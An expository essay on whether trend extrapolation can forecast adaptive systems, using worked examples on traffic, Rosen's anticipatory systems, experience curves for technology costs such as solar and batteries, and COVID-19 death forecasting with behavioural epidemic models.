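# Can Extrapolation Forecast Systems That Learn and Adapt?

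## Extrapolation and systems that learn

To extrapolate is to forecast a quantity by continuing a pattern in its past values. A forecaster fits a rule to those values and uses it to predict later ones. This takes little effort and no theory of why the quantity changes. Companies extrapolate sales, and governments extrapolate tax receipts and school enrolment.

Extrapolation is harder to justify in an adaptive system, whose members change their behavior in response to past events or their own expectations. In a stock market, for example, traders who notice a pattern in prices can trade on it, and their trades move the prices. By contrast, the orbit of Mars does not change when astronomers publish a table of its positions. Learning can break a pattern, but it can also sustain or accelerate a trend, so knowing that people learn is not enough to tell whether extrapolation will fail.

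### Three simple methods

Let y(t) be the value of the series in period t, and let F(t+h) be the forecast made in period t for period t+h, where h is the forecast horizon.

The simplest method is the persistence forecast, which sets every future value equal to the last one:

F(t+h) = y(t)

A trend forecast continues a direction. For a linear trend the forecaster finds the straight line that lies closest to the past values, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, and extends it. With intercept a and slope b, the forecast is

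F(t+h) = a + b(t+h)

For an exponential trend the forecaster estimates a constant growth rate g and compounds it:

F(t+h) = y(t) × (1+g)^h

Exponential smoothing, despite its name, has nothing to do with exponential growth. The forecaster keeps a running level L and mixes each new observation into it, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

L(t) = αy(t) + (1−α)L(t−1), and F(t+h) = L(t)

The same formula can be written as L(t) = L(t−1) + α[y(t) − L(t−1)], so each period the forecaster corrects the old level by a fraction α of the latest error. Older observations count for less and less, with weights α, α(1−α), α(1−α)² and so on. If α is 1, the method is persistence. On a series that rises by b every period, the one-step forecasts end up too low by b/α, so many forecasters smooth the slope as well as the level.

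All these formulas assume that the process that produced the data will continue. In *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*, the philosopher Roberto Poli says that forecasting in general assumes the forces that shaped the past and present will still apply as the future unfolds. The formulas allow for random noise, and exponential smoothing also copes with slow drift, but none of them allows for a structural break, which is a lasting change in the relationship on which the forecast is based.

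### Judging a forecast

Suppose a series has the values 100, 110 and 121. A curve with 10% growth per period passes through all three points, and so does a parabola whose steps grow by one each time (10, 11, then 12). Their forecasts for the next period are nearly the same, 133.1 and 133, but ten periods after the last observation they are 314 and 286. A forecaster can't use the fit to the first three points to choose between the curves, because both fit perfectly. With enough adjustable coefficients, a forecaster can fit any record, including its noise.

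Forecasters judge a method on data they did not use to build it. They fit it to the early part of a record, forecast the later part and measure the errors. In a stricter version, they move the start of the forecast forward one period at a time and refit the method at each step, using only the values available then.

Whether an average error of 5% is good depends on how much the series moves from one period to the next. A common measure therefore divides the method's average absolute error by that of persistence over the same periods. A ratio below 1 means that the method was more accurate than simply repeating the last known value. Persistence can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, so that each change is pure noise with an average of zero, no method that uses only the series' past can have a smaller expected squared error.

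### A series that people respond to

Suppose the number of cars entering a town each day, in thousands, is 100, 110 and 121 in three successive years. Once traffic passes 120, enough drivers take the train to cut its growth from 10% a year to 5%. The forecasts made in the third year and the actual numbers are as follows.

| | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 121.0 | 121.0 | 121.0 |
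| Linear trend | 131.3 | 141.8 | 152.3 |
| Exponential trend | 133.1 | 146.4 | 161.1 |
| Exponential smoothing (α = 0.5, starting at 100) | 113.0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |
| Outcome | 127.1 | 133.4 | 140.1 |

The exponential trend fitted the past perfectly but misses the first outcome by 6.05. Persistence misses it by the same amount in the other direction, and is slightly more accurate than the exponential trend from the second year on. The linear trend comes closest of the four, but only because a straight line happens to understate 10% growth.

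A more sophisticated method of extrapolation would not have helped. A second town could have the same record but no threshold, so that its traffic goes on to 133. Any method that uses only the record must give both towns the same forecast, and because the outcomes differ by 6, that forecast will be wrong by at least 3 in one of them. Testing on held-back data would not reveal the problem either. A forecaster who fits the growth rate to 100 and 110 and tests it on 121 finds no error, and a longer record from below 120 would only make the method look more reliable.

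The example is one of four distinct situations. When a trend is steady, there is no threshold and extrapolation works. The town has a fixed response rule, so drivers always react in the same way to the same level of traffic. A forecaster who knows the rule can build it into a structural model, which represents the causes of behaviour as well as the pattern in the data, and will forecast 127 correctly. Forecasters who don't know the rule still make only limited errors. After seeing 127, one who extends only the latest growth rate of 5% forecasts the following year correctly. One who averages all three growth rates forecasts 138 when the outcome is 133, and takes much longer to become accurate again.

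Suppose drivers learn from experience. A recession pushes traffic back to 100, and it then climbs along the same path as before. Because drivers found the crowded roads bearable, their threshold has risen to 140, so traffic continues from 121 to 133. The trend forecast is now right. The structural model, with its threshold still at 120, predicts 127, and its error is as large as the trend forecast's was the first time. Experience has changed the drivers' response rule. If it does so in a regular way, say by raising the threshold by 20 after every episode of crowding, a forecaster can add this learning rule to the model and make it accurate again.

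In Poli's account, living systems, including psychological and social ones, differ from other systems in having one layer of rules for dealing with their surroundings and a higher layer that can change those rules. The changes may be random or may follow inborn or acquired patterns. A forecaster can hope to model only the patterned changes, and will have little data on them. A forecaster can observe traffic growth every year but the threshold only when it is crossed, and needs several crossings to see how the threshold moves.

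In the remaining situation, options appear that nobody in the system has had before, such as the town's first metro line. A record of drivers who could choose only between the car and an old train doesn't contain their response to the metro, and neither does a learning rule fitted to that record. If other towns have built metros, the forecaster can use their experience. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, held a workshop on the limits of prediction in August 2016, and its account of the meeting ranks the difficulties in a similar order. It describes chaos, in which small errors in measuring the starting point grow, as a fairly mild challenge compared with evolution, adaptation and innovation.

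### Rosen's anticipatory systems

So far the drivers have only reacted to existing traffic. People also act on what they expect, and some theorists hold that ordinary dynamic models therefore can't describe them. The idea comes mainly from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's *Anticipatory Systems* (2012), which he wrote in 1979 and first published in 1985.

Rosen contrasts anticipatory systems with reactive ones. In a reactive system, the next state follows from present and past states. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, write this as an equation that computes the future state from the present state and some fixed parameters. An anticipatory system in the strict sense would change now because of something that happens later, and scientists have routinely ruled such systems out because they would put the effect before the cause. Rosen proposes a substitute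 that avoids this problem. An organism can carry a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and use the predictions to control its present behaviour. He thought that most biological behaviour works this way, from the molecular level up, and that social and political activity essentially does too.

Poli describes the mechanism as having three parts: a system S, a model M of S, and a set of effectors E through which M can act on S. M has to run faster than S, so its present state corresponds to a later state of S. The possible states are divided into desirable and undesirable ones. As long as M stays in desirable states, the effectors do nothing. When M enters an undesirable state, S is on course to follow, and the effectors steer S away before it gets there. Soto-Astorga and Letelier add that M counts as a predictive model only if translating the surroundings into the model and running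 it forward gives the same result as waiting and then translating the later surroundings.

Rosen concluded that behaviour of this kind needs "an entirely new paradigm", one that extends the reactive paradigm without replacing it. Poli is more critical, listing the use of non-anticipatory models for anticipatory behaviour as one way a model can be bad. *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory* is milder and holds that the reactive paradigm still applies to certain types of systems.

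Taken literally, the claim that reactive equations cannot describe an anticipatory system is wrong. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, starts from the usual formula, in which the next state depends on the present state and on the system's prediction of the next state:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), x*(t+1))

He then points out that a prediction has two dates, the time it is about and the time at which the system makes it. The prediction x*(t+1) exists at time t. It is also part of the system that makes it, so a formula that already contains the total state x(t) lists the prediction twice. The consequence takes one line of algebra. Let G stand for the internal model, which turns the present state into a prediction. Then

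x(t+1) = F(x(t), G(x(t))) = H(x(t))

and H is a reactive equation of the ordinary kind. Chrisley confines his argument to systems in which the equations describe real causes, and he keeps the longer formula as the most general one, because the physical parts that carry a prediction may also affect behaviour in some other way. Neither point lets the future act on the present.

Rosen's followers do not dispute this. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, states that such systems leave causality intact, and Soto-Astorga and Letelier also reject backward causation. Evolution or experience built the internal model from the past. In Rosen's defence, a description may be possible but unhelpful. He compares anticipatory systems with closed-loop ones, in which a system's output feeds back into its input. An ordinary equation of state also describes a heating system with a thermostat,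 but it still helps an engineer to know that the thermostat is there.

H works on the complete state, including everyone's expectations, but a forecaster usually has only a single series of observed numbers. In the traffic example, suppose that drivers want to avoid a traffic level of 132, expect growth of 10% a year, and switch to the train whenever they expect next year's traffic to exceed 132. Since 132 divided by 1.1 is 120, they switch when traffic exceeds 120, the same threshold as in the reactive version. The reactive and anticipatory versions therefore produce the same data and the same forecasts, and no analysis of the traffic counts can tell them apart. But the two kinds of drivers behave differently when expectations change. If a newspaper persuades drivers that traffic will grow by 20%, the anticipatory drivers start to switch above 110, and a forecaster who assumed a fixed threshold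 of 120 will not know why.

The internal model can fail for the same reason as a forecaster's, which is that the world no longer matches the one it was built from. Judith Rosen gives an example in her preface to the second edition of her father's book. In western New York State, native plants start to go dormant in the second half of August, when the days shorten, well before the cold arrives. Many of the garden flowers sold there as annuals are perennials from places without such winters, and they bloom until the first freeze kills them. Growers exploit the same weakness when they imitate the season that triggers flowering so that poinsettias are ready for Christmas. She writes that nothing inside a model reveals that the world it was built from has changed. A plant that uses day length to prepare for winter is also extrapolating, because natural selection shaped that response under past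 conditions.

A further difficulty is that people can change an outcome by acting on their predictions of it. The drivers predicted traffic of 133, acted on that prediction, and got 127. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that organisms help to make their own environments, so they restate Rosen's condition for a good model as a fixed point, a prediction that remains true once its own effects are counted. Such a prediction may not exist. If all the drivers expect 133, they switch and traffic comes to 127, but if they all expect 127, they stay in their cars and it comes to 133.

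### What this means for forecasting and foresight

Louie presents Rosen's theory as the conceptual basis of foresight studies, the field that explores possible futures so that people can prepare for them. Poli more carefully separates anticipation, the subject of Rosen's theory, from forecasting and scenario work. In his account, forecasting uses the past to predict the future, while scenario work prepares people for developments they could not have foreseen. In both, one system studies the future of another, whereas anticipation is part of how the studied system itself functions. He considers all three compatible and finds forecasts and scenarios useful in practice, so his position does not support abandoning extrapolation.

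Poli's later work uses "anticipation" somewhat differently. Poli (2015), in *Social foresight*, treats forecast, foresight and anticipation as three levels of futures studies, and distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Poli (2020), in *Anticipation*, defines anticipation as translating the results of forecast and foresight exercises into action, as when a town council reads a traffic forecast and builds a bypass. The town is then also an anticipatory system in Rosen's sense, with the published forecast as its internal model, and the forecaster is no longer outside the system.

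Poli also takes from Rosen an argument about side effects. A model of one activity leaves out the variables that the activity does not use, but those variables can still interact with everything else. For example, drivers who give up their cars fill the trains, and the crowding may lead some of them to drive again. Side effects will therefore occur even if the model and the effectors are perfect, and every model of a sufficiently complex system will eventually diverge from that system. This seems right, but it counts against structural models as much as against trend lines. It also doesn't show when the divergence will come, which matters because a model that goes wrong only after thirty years is good enough for most purposes.

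The theory is not an alternative to extrapolation as a forecasting method. Rosen says he is not concerned with techniques of extrapolation, or even with whether a system's internal model is good, so his theory provides no forecast errors to compare with those of persistence forecasts. In *Anticipation*, Poli warns that the term "anticipation" could come to cover too many different things. *Making anticipatory systems more robust* suggests that Rosen's framework may need strengthening before it can deal with disruptive and open-ended social change.

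This example gives forecasters a reason to collect a different kind of data. In the third year, traffic stood at 121 after growing exactly 10% each year, and the counts contained no sign of the coming slowdown. A survey that asked drivers what they expected next year, and at what point they would take the train, might have detected it. Drivers do not always do what they say they will, so their answers would need to be tested against later outcomes, like any other forecast.

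## Technology costs that fall with experience

As workers build more of the same aircraft, they get faster at it, while their managers rearrange the factory and engineers simplify the parts. An aircraft industry is therefore an adaptive system, but its costs can still follow a very regular path. In 1936, Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. The learning in this case is steady enough to produce the trend, unlike the change in the drivers' response rule that ruined a forecast in the traffic example.

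### Cost against experience and cost against time

Let c(t) be the cost of one unit in year t, adjusted for inflation, and let Z(t) be cumulative production, the number of units made up to then. Wright's law, also called the experience curve or learning curve, is

c(t) = A × Z(t)^(−b)

Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Early studies suggested that the cost falls by 20% per doubling, which would make b about 0.32.

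The rival form leaves production out. Forecasters call it Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. For costs it becomes an exponential trend in time:

c(t) = B × e^(−μt)

Under Wright's law costs stop falling when production stops, while under Moore's law they go on falling regardless. The two still give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows at a steady rate r. Put Z(t) = Z(0) × e^(rt) into Wright's formula and it becomes

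c(t) = A × Z(0)^(−b) × e^(−brt)

which is Moore's formula with μ = br. Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

Suppose a product costs 100, its cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, and each doubling takes two years. Each year multiplies the cost by the square root of 0.8, a fall of 10.6%, so after ten years the product costs 33. Growth then slows so that a doubling takes four years. The cost still falls 20% per doubling, but now only 5.4% per year. Eight years later the product costs 21, while a forecaster who extended the earlier yearly trend would have expected 13.

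The break is sharper if factories keep making the same number each year. In this example, the last year's output is 29% of everything ever made, so the total takes 3.4 years to double, then 6.8 years to double again, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

This robustness is useful, but an experience curve gives only a conditional forecast. It predicts the cost at a given level of cumulative production, and the forecaster has to estimate separately when production will reach that level.

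### Tests on past costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They compared six formulas by testing each one on held-back data, with many starting years, and recording the error in the logarithm of the cost.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as accurate except mainly at long horizons. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 0.025 a year. A formula based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, was clearly worse only at short horizons. Another formula, which combined Wright's law with a time trend, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as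 between formulas.

How large an error should a forecaster expect? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the trend in time. In their model the logarithm of cost falls each year by an average amount μ, plus or minus noise with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it for h years. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is

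K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope, which repeats in every year of the forecast, so this term exceeds the first when h is larger than m. For solar modules K was about 0.15, which gives the following typical errors, each given as the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low.

| Years ahead | Slope from 5 yearly changes | Slope from 33 yearly changes |
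|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes so that they could make as many as possible. The errors grew with the horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once the model allowed for these runs, it matched the errors well. The measured errors include the effect of structural breaks in some of the records. Beyond about eleven years, there were signs that costs fell more slowly than forecast.

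The formula also shows when a trend forecast beats persistence. A persistence forecast ignores the slope, so its expected squared error is K²h + μ²h². The trend forecast is better if μ² is greater than K²/m, which means m must be greater than (K/μ)². Solar modules got about 10% cheaper each year, so three yearly changes are enough. Primary aluminium got only 2% cheaper each year and has a K of 0.08, so the trend forecast requires more than sixteen. Runs of good and bad years increase both numbers.

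*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise for Wright's law on 51 technologies. The experience curve forecasts used the true future production figures, which should have been a large advantage, but they were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from the trend in time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

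Cumulative production grows more steadily than annual production because a running total smooths out fluctuations. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of annual growth was about 26 percentage points for production but only 4 for cumulative production. Most of the technologies therefore came close to the steady growth under which the two laws coincide. For solar modules, for example, the slope of the time trend was 12.13% a year, and multiplying the experience exponent by the growth of cumulative production gave 12.09%.

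So these tests support extrapolation in general much more than they support Wright's law in particular. Nagy and colleagues say that telling the two laws apart requires cases in which production did not grow exponentially, which their database lacks. Lafond and colleagues cite some evidence against Wright's law. Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

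### Energy costs and official projections

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the experience curve to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They tested the curve by forecasting costs from a series of past dates, using the deployment that actually followed. For solar, wind and batteries, most outcomes fell inside the 95% range. Forecasts for electrolysers, which had a short and erratic record, were less accurate, but their ranges were also much wider.

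Nine modelling teams produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, and these projections informed climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which amounts to 80% over the decade, compared with 23% under the average projection. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, also projected solar costs that were far too high, even in its most optimistic scenarios.

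Many of these models contained Wright's law, and their builders went wrong mostly by assuming that experience would soon stop lowering costs. They added floors below which costs could not fall, and limits on how fast a technology could spread. Without such limits, the models tended to produce implausibly rapid deployment. But solar costs fell below one floor after another, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors.

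The comparison favours the experience curve because Way and colleagues gave it the actual deployment figures, while the other teams had to estimate deployment themselves. Those teams also did not intend their projections as forecasts. A fairer test is Farmer and Makhijani's 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, which used Wright's law and was far more accurate than any of the projections. But extrapolation can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which expert judgement, Wright's law and Moore's law all tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred.

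Forecasters who want a cost for a particular year still have to forecast deployment. Way and colleagues avoided this by choosing deployment scenarios. In the fastest scenario, their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. Forecasters usually predict deployment with an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard way of fitting these curves and notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

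### Solar and battery costs since then

Solar electricity has recently stopped getting cheaper. The usual measure is the levelised cost, which spreads the expense of building, financing and running a plant over all the electricity it produces. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports that this cost rose by 0.6% in 2024. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that it rose again in 2025, from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that by July 2026 the agency described solar and onshore wind costs as levelling off.

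In 2024 the cost of installing solar plants fell by more than 10%, but the cost of solar electricity did not fall, because financing costs, the output of the plants and shifts in market share outweighed the saving. An experience curve may therefore still hold for solar panels while becoming unreliable for solar electricity.

Two years of flat costs do not refute even the second curve. A forecaster who expected costs to fall by 10% a year would now be wrong by about 0.23 in logarithms, which is close to the typical two-year error of 0.22 if electricity costs are as noisy as module prices were. Solar costs also rose in the mid-2000s, before falling by 15% a year for a decade.

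Nagy and colleagues extrapolated the trend over time to forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. They estimated that electricity from large plants costs about two-thirds as much, which implies 1.3 cents. To reach that from $44 per megawatt-hour, or 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs would have to fall by about 70% in five years, or somewhat less after allowing for inflation. The central forecast looks far too low, though the actual cost may well fall within the wide range.

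The average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research company BloombergNEF. That works out to a fall of 16% a year. The annual decline slowed from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reports an expected price of $105 for 2026.

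These figures are prices, which can move differently from costs. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 fall partly to cheaper battery chemistry and partly to excess factory capacity and intense competition. Excess capacity can push prices down faster than learning lowers costs, and some of that fall may reverse when the excess ends.

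### Which way the cause runs

An experience curve shows that costs fall as production rises. Production may lower costs, but lower prices may instead attract more buyers and so raise production. The economist William Nordhaus set out this problem in 2014 with a simple model. For example, suppose nobody learns anything from production. Costs fall by 5% a year because of progress elsewhere in the economy, demand would grow by 10% a year even at constant prices, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%. Production then grows by 15% a year. A plot of cost against cumulative production will still show an experience curve, with costs falling about 21% per doubling, even though experience has no effect on them.

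This matters a great deal to a government that wants to subsidise production to make a technology cheaper, and to anyone forecasting costs after growth has changed, but hardly at all to a forecaster who expects growth to continue as before.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American arms production in the Second World War to separate cause from effect. The army ordered what it needed for battle, largely regardless of price, so falling costs could not explain the growth in orders. Production also rose steeply and then levelled off or fell, which helps separate the effect of cumulative production from that of time. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours needed for each car continued to fall.

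The researchers assembled three datasets and, in each, estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with a constant monthly trend.

| Data | Fall per doubling, with the time trend taken out | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
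| Army contract prices, 10 indices | 7% | 54% |

Experience lowered costs, but by less than the classic 20% per doubling, and outside progress lowered them too. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that the two mattered to a roughly similar degree.

The result changes the forecast in the earlier example. Suppose half of the original 10.6% yearly fall came from experience and half from the passage of time. When the growth of cumulative production halves, only the part due to experience slows, so costs fall by 8.0% a year. After eight years the product costs 17, about midway between the 13 predicted by Moore's law and the 21 predicted by Wright's. A change in growth makes both forecasts less accurate, but it affects the experience curve less than the trend in time.

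Wartime factories are a special case because they mostly made fixed designs over a few years, whereas solar manufacturers have changed their products over decades. The averages also hide large differences between products. Mishina found that productivity in making the B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped improving when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with the armoured car. The contract prices are the weakest of the three data sets. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each branch of the army have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original figure. They also had no data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war and may account for part of both effects.

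### Technologies that did not get cheaper

The technologies in these tests are not a random sample. Much of the data comes from published experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a product whose cost fell with experience. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. They made that decision using each technology's full record, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. Their error estimates therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving.

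Way and colleagues say that costs after inflation have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago because better extraction methods have only made up for the exhaustion of the easiest deposits. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Farmer and Lafond could not rule out that the cost of coal follows a random walk with no trend. If it does, the right extrapolation is that the cost will stay at its current level.

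Nuclear power is the most awkward case because its costs rose as the industry gained experience. Electricity from new American plants became two to three times as expensive over several decades. A forecaster who assumed the usual 20% fall in cost per doubling would have been badly wrong. For decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were also too low, by a factor of about three. A forecaster who extended nuclear power's own record might have done better, but Farmer and Lafond's test cannot show whether this is so, because nuclear power was among the 13 technologies they removed.

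Theory is little help in predicting which technologies will behave like solar panels and which like reactors. It suggests that complex designs, in which engineers have to change many parts together, should improve slowly and modular ones quickly. But Way and colleagues report that modularity explains only a small fraction of the differences in how fast technologies improve. Forecasters therefore depend on a technology's own cost record, which a new technology doesn't have. They can ask experts instead, but in retrospective comparisons experts have been less reliable than extrapolation.

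## Epidemics in which people change their behaviour

An epidemic is at first almost ideal for extrapolation. Each infected person infects several others, so cases multiply by about the same factor every week, and an exponential trend fits them closely. Then people notice the deaths, and they stay at home, wear masks and accept restrictions. This reaction ends the growth that caused it, whereas the manufacturers' learning described in the previous section sustained the cost trends.

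During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research teams sent weekly forecasts in a standard format to a public archive run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The archive recorded the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so researchers can compare extrapolation with other methods on a very large scale.

### How caution produces waves

The SEIR model divides a population of N people into four groups. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease, exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, infectious people (I) can pass it on, and removed people (R) have recovered or died. The number of new infections each day is

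β × I × S/N

where the transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The newly infected spend a few days in group E and then D days in group I. Over those D days each of them infects, on average,

Rt = β × D × S/N

other people. This is the reproduction number. Infections grow when it is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. If β is constant and Rt starts at 2.5, Rt drops below 1 only after 60% of the population has caught the disease. The model then produces a single huge wave.

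Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, let β fall when deaths rise. They call their model SEIRb, with a b for behaviour, and its transmission rate is

β = β0 × w / (1 + αf)^γ

β0 is the transmission rate when people take no precautions, w adjusts for the weather, and α and γ set the strength of the reaction. The perceived risk f is a smoothed version of the recent death rate, so it lags the actual rate. The delay differs for rising and falling risk because people may take up precautions faster than they drop them. The response is endogenous, meaning that the model generates it from its own state and nobody has to enter the date of a lockdown.

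Suppose that Rt would be 2.5 without caution, that almost everyone is still susceptible, and that γ is 1 and α is 0.3, with f measured in deaths per million people per day. Then

Rt = 2.5 / (1 + 0.3f)

which equals 1 when f is 5. At 10 deaths Rt is 0.63 and the epidemic shrinks, while at 2 deaths it is 1.56 and the epidemic grows. If people reacted at once, deaths would settle at 5. But deaths follow infections by weeks, and people take more time to notice them. To see the effect of the delay, let deaths multiply by Rt in each period, and let Rt depend on deaths two periods earlier. Deaths that start at 1 per million per day climb to 15 in period 4, fall to 1.3 in period 9 and climb again to 12 in period 15. By the time people are most cautious the wave is already receding, and by the time they relax fully the next one has begun.

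Between the two peaks, Rt ranges from 0.46 to 1.80 but averages 0.98. Rt cannot stay far above 1 or far below it for long, because people react when deaths mount and lose their fear when deaths fall. The table shows two forecasts made in period 2 of the example.

| Deaths per million per day | 1 period ahead | 5 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | 11.9 | 295 |
| Persistence | 5.3 | 5.3 |
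| Outcome | 10.2 | 4.0 |

The trend forecast is much the better one at first and absurd later on.

### Forecasting deaths up to 20 weeks ahead

Rahmandad and colleagues first looked at which kinds of model had done well in the CDC archive. They collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths, made by 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021. The forecasts covered 57 locations (the United States as a whole and its states and territories) and reached 1 to 20 weeks ahead. About half of the modelling groups used SEIR-type models. Another 38% fitted curves, regressions or machine-learning models to the data without representing how the disease spreads, and 12% used ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several models.

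On average, errors grew by 8% with each additional week ahead. Curve fitting and ensembles beat ordinary SEIR-type models for the first few weeks, but the SEIR-type models did better beyond four to five weeks. Following recent data closely, as a flexible curve can, is enough for a few weeks because many of the people who will die in that time are already infected. Forecasts further ahead depend on infections that have not happened yet, and a model of transmission excludes many outcomes that a fitted curve could produce.

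One group of SEIR-type models did best on average at both short and long range. Their builders reset the model just before each forecast, adjusting its numbers of exposed and infectious people to match the latest data. Without this step, a simulation that has drifted from reality starts its forecast with the wrong numbers. Only 9% of the models were reset this way, and the teams that did it may also have been more skilful.

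These are correlations, so Rahmandad and colleagues built a model, SEIRb, to test the features that seemed to help. The model is very simple and leaves out vaccines, virus variants, age groups and travel. They fitted it separately to each of 53 states and territories on 46 dates, using only deaths and cases reported up to the previous day, and compared 46,116 forecasts with the outcomes. Then they removed one feature at a time.

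- Without the behavioural response, the model did clearly worse than the median of all the models' forecasts, and worse than most of the individual models.
- Without resetting, it lost accuracy at short range, but not beyond eight weeks.
- Without the weather, it lost accuracy mainly at long range.

The full model beat the median forecast, which is hard to do. It ranked among the ten best models for short-range forecasts and second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead.

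Persistence also beat a surprising number of the 61 models. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute this to the reproduction number, Rt, tending to move towards 1. When Rt is 1, each infectious person infects one other on average, so infections stay level, and so do deaths a few weeks later. A forecaster who uses persistence is therefore relying, perhaps unknowingly, on the public's reaction to keep Rt near 1. The best models still beat persistence at every horizon, but their lead stopped growing after 12 weeks.

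The evidence for SEIRb has a serious weakness, which its builders point out. They kept later data out of each forecast, but they already knew how the pandemic had gone when they chose the equations, and they think this probably helped. There were also fewer independent tests than comparisons, because the states' epidemics rose and fell together. A model that happened to predict the autumn 2020 peak would score well in dozens of places at once. The test ends before vaccines and the Delta variant changed the course of deaths.

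One piece of evidence is free of hindsight because the forecasts were submitted at the time. It comes from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which was among the leaders at long range. In the model's main scenario, authorities imposed restrictions once deaths in a place passed 8 per million per day and later lifted them. Rahmandad and colleagues could find an endogenous response like this in no other model in the archive. However, this is a single example, and another leader, YYG-ParamSearch, apparently did well without such a response.

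### Forecasts made during the pandemic

The archive's own evaluations cover only the first four weeks in detail, but they assess ranges as well as single numbers. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The evaluators scored the whole forecast with a measure that rises as the intervals get wider and as outcomes fall further outside them.

The results for deaths were respectable. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. Eighteen had less error than a persistence forecast with a range around it. The archive's ensemble had 39% less error than persistence and was the only model to beat it in every location. The ensemble was seldom the best model for any single forecast but rarely among the bad ones, because the mistakes of separate teams partly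 cancel out.

Even so, the models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Only 7 of the 28 models assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Forecasts of cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them, made one to four weeks ahead. Only 7 of 22 teams beat persistence at state level, and 11 did so nationally. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. Teams most often forecast an increase for weeks that turned out to be the peak. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

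Deaths are easier to forecast than cases, partly because reported cases give several weeks' warning of deaths, while cases have no equally good early signal. Also, only 3 of the 26 case models assumed any change in the public's behaviour. It is hard to say how much this worsened the forecasts, because new variants caused some of the worst errors. While cases were rising or falling, persistence beat most teams only because its forecast range was wider.

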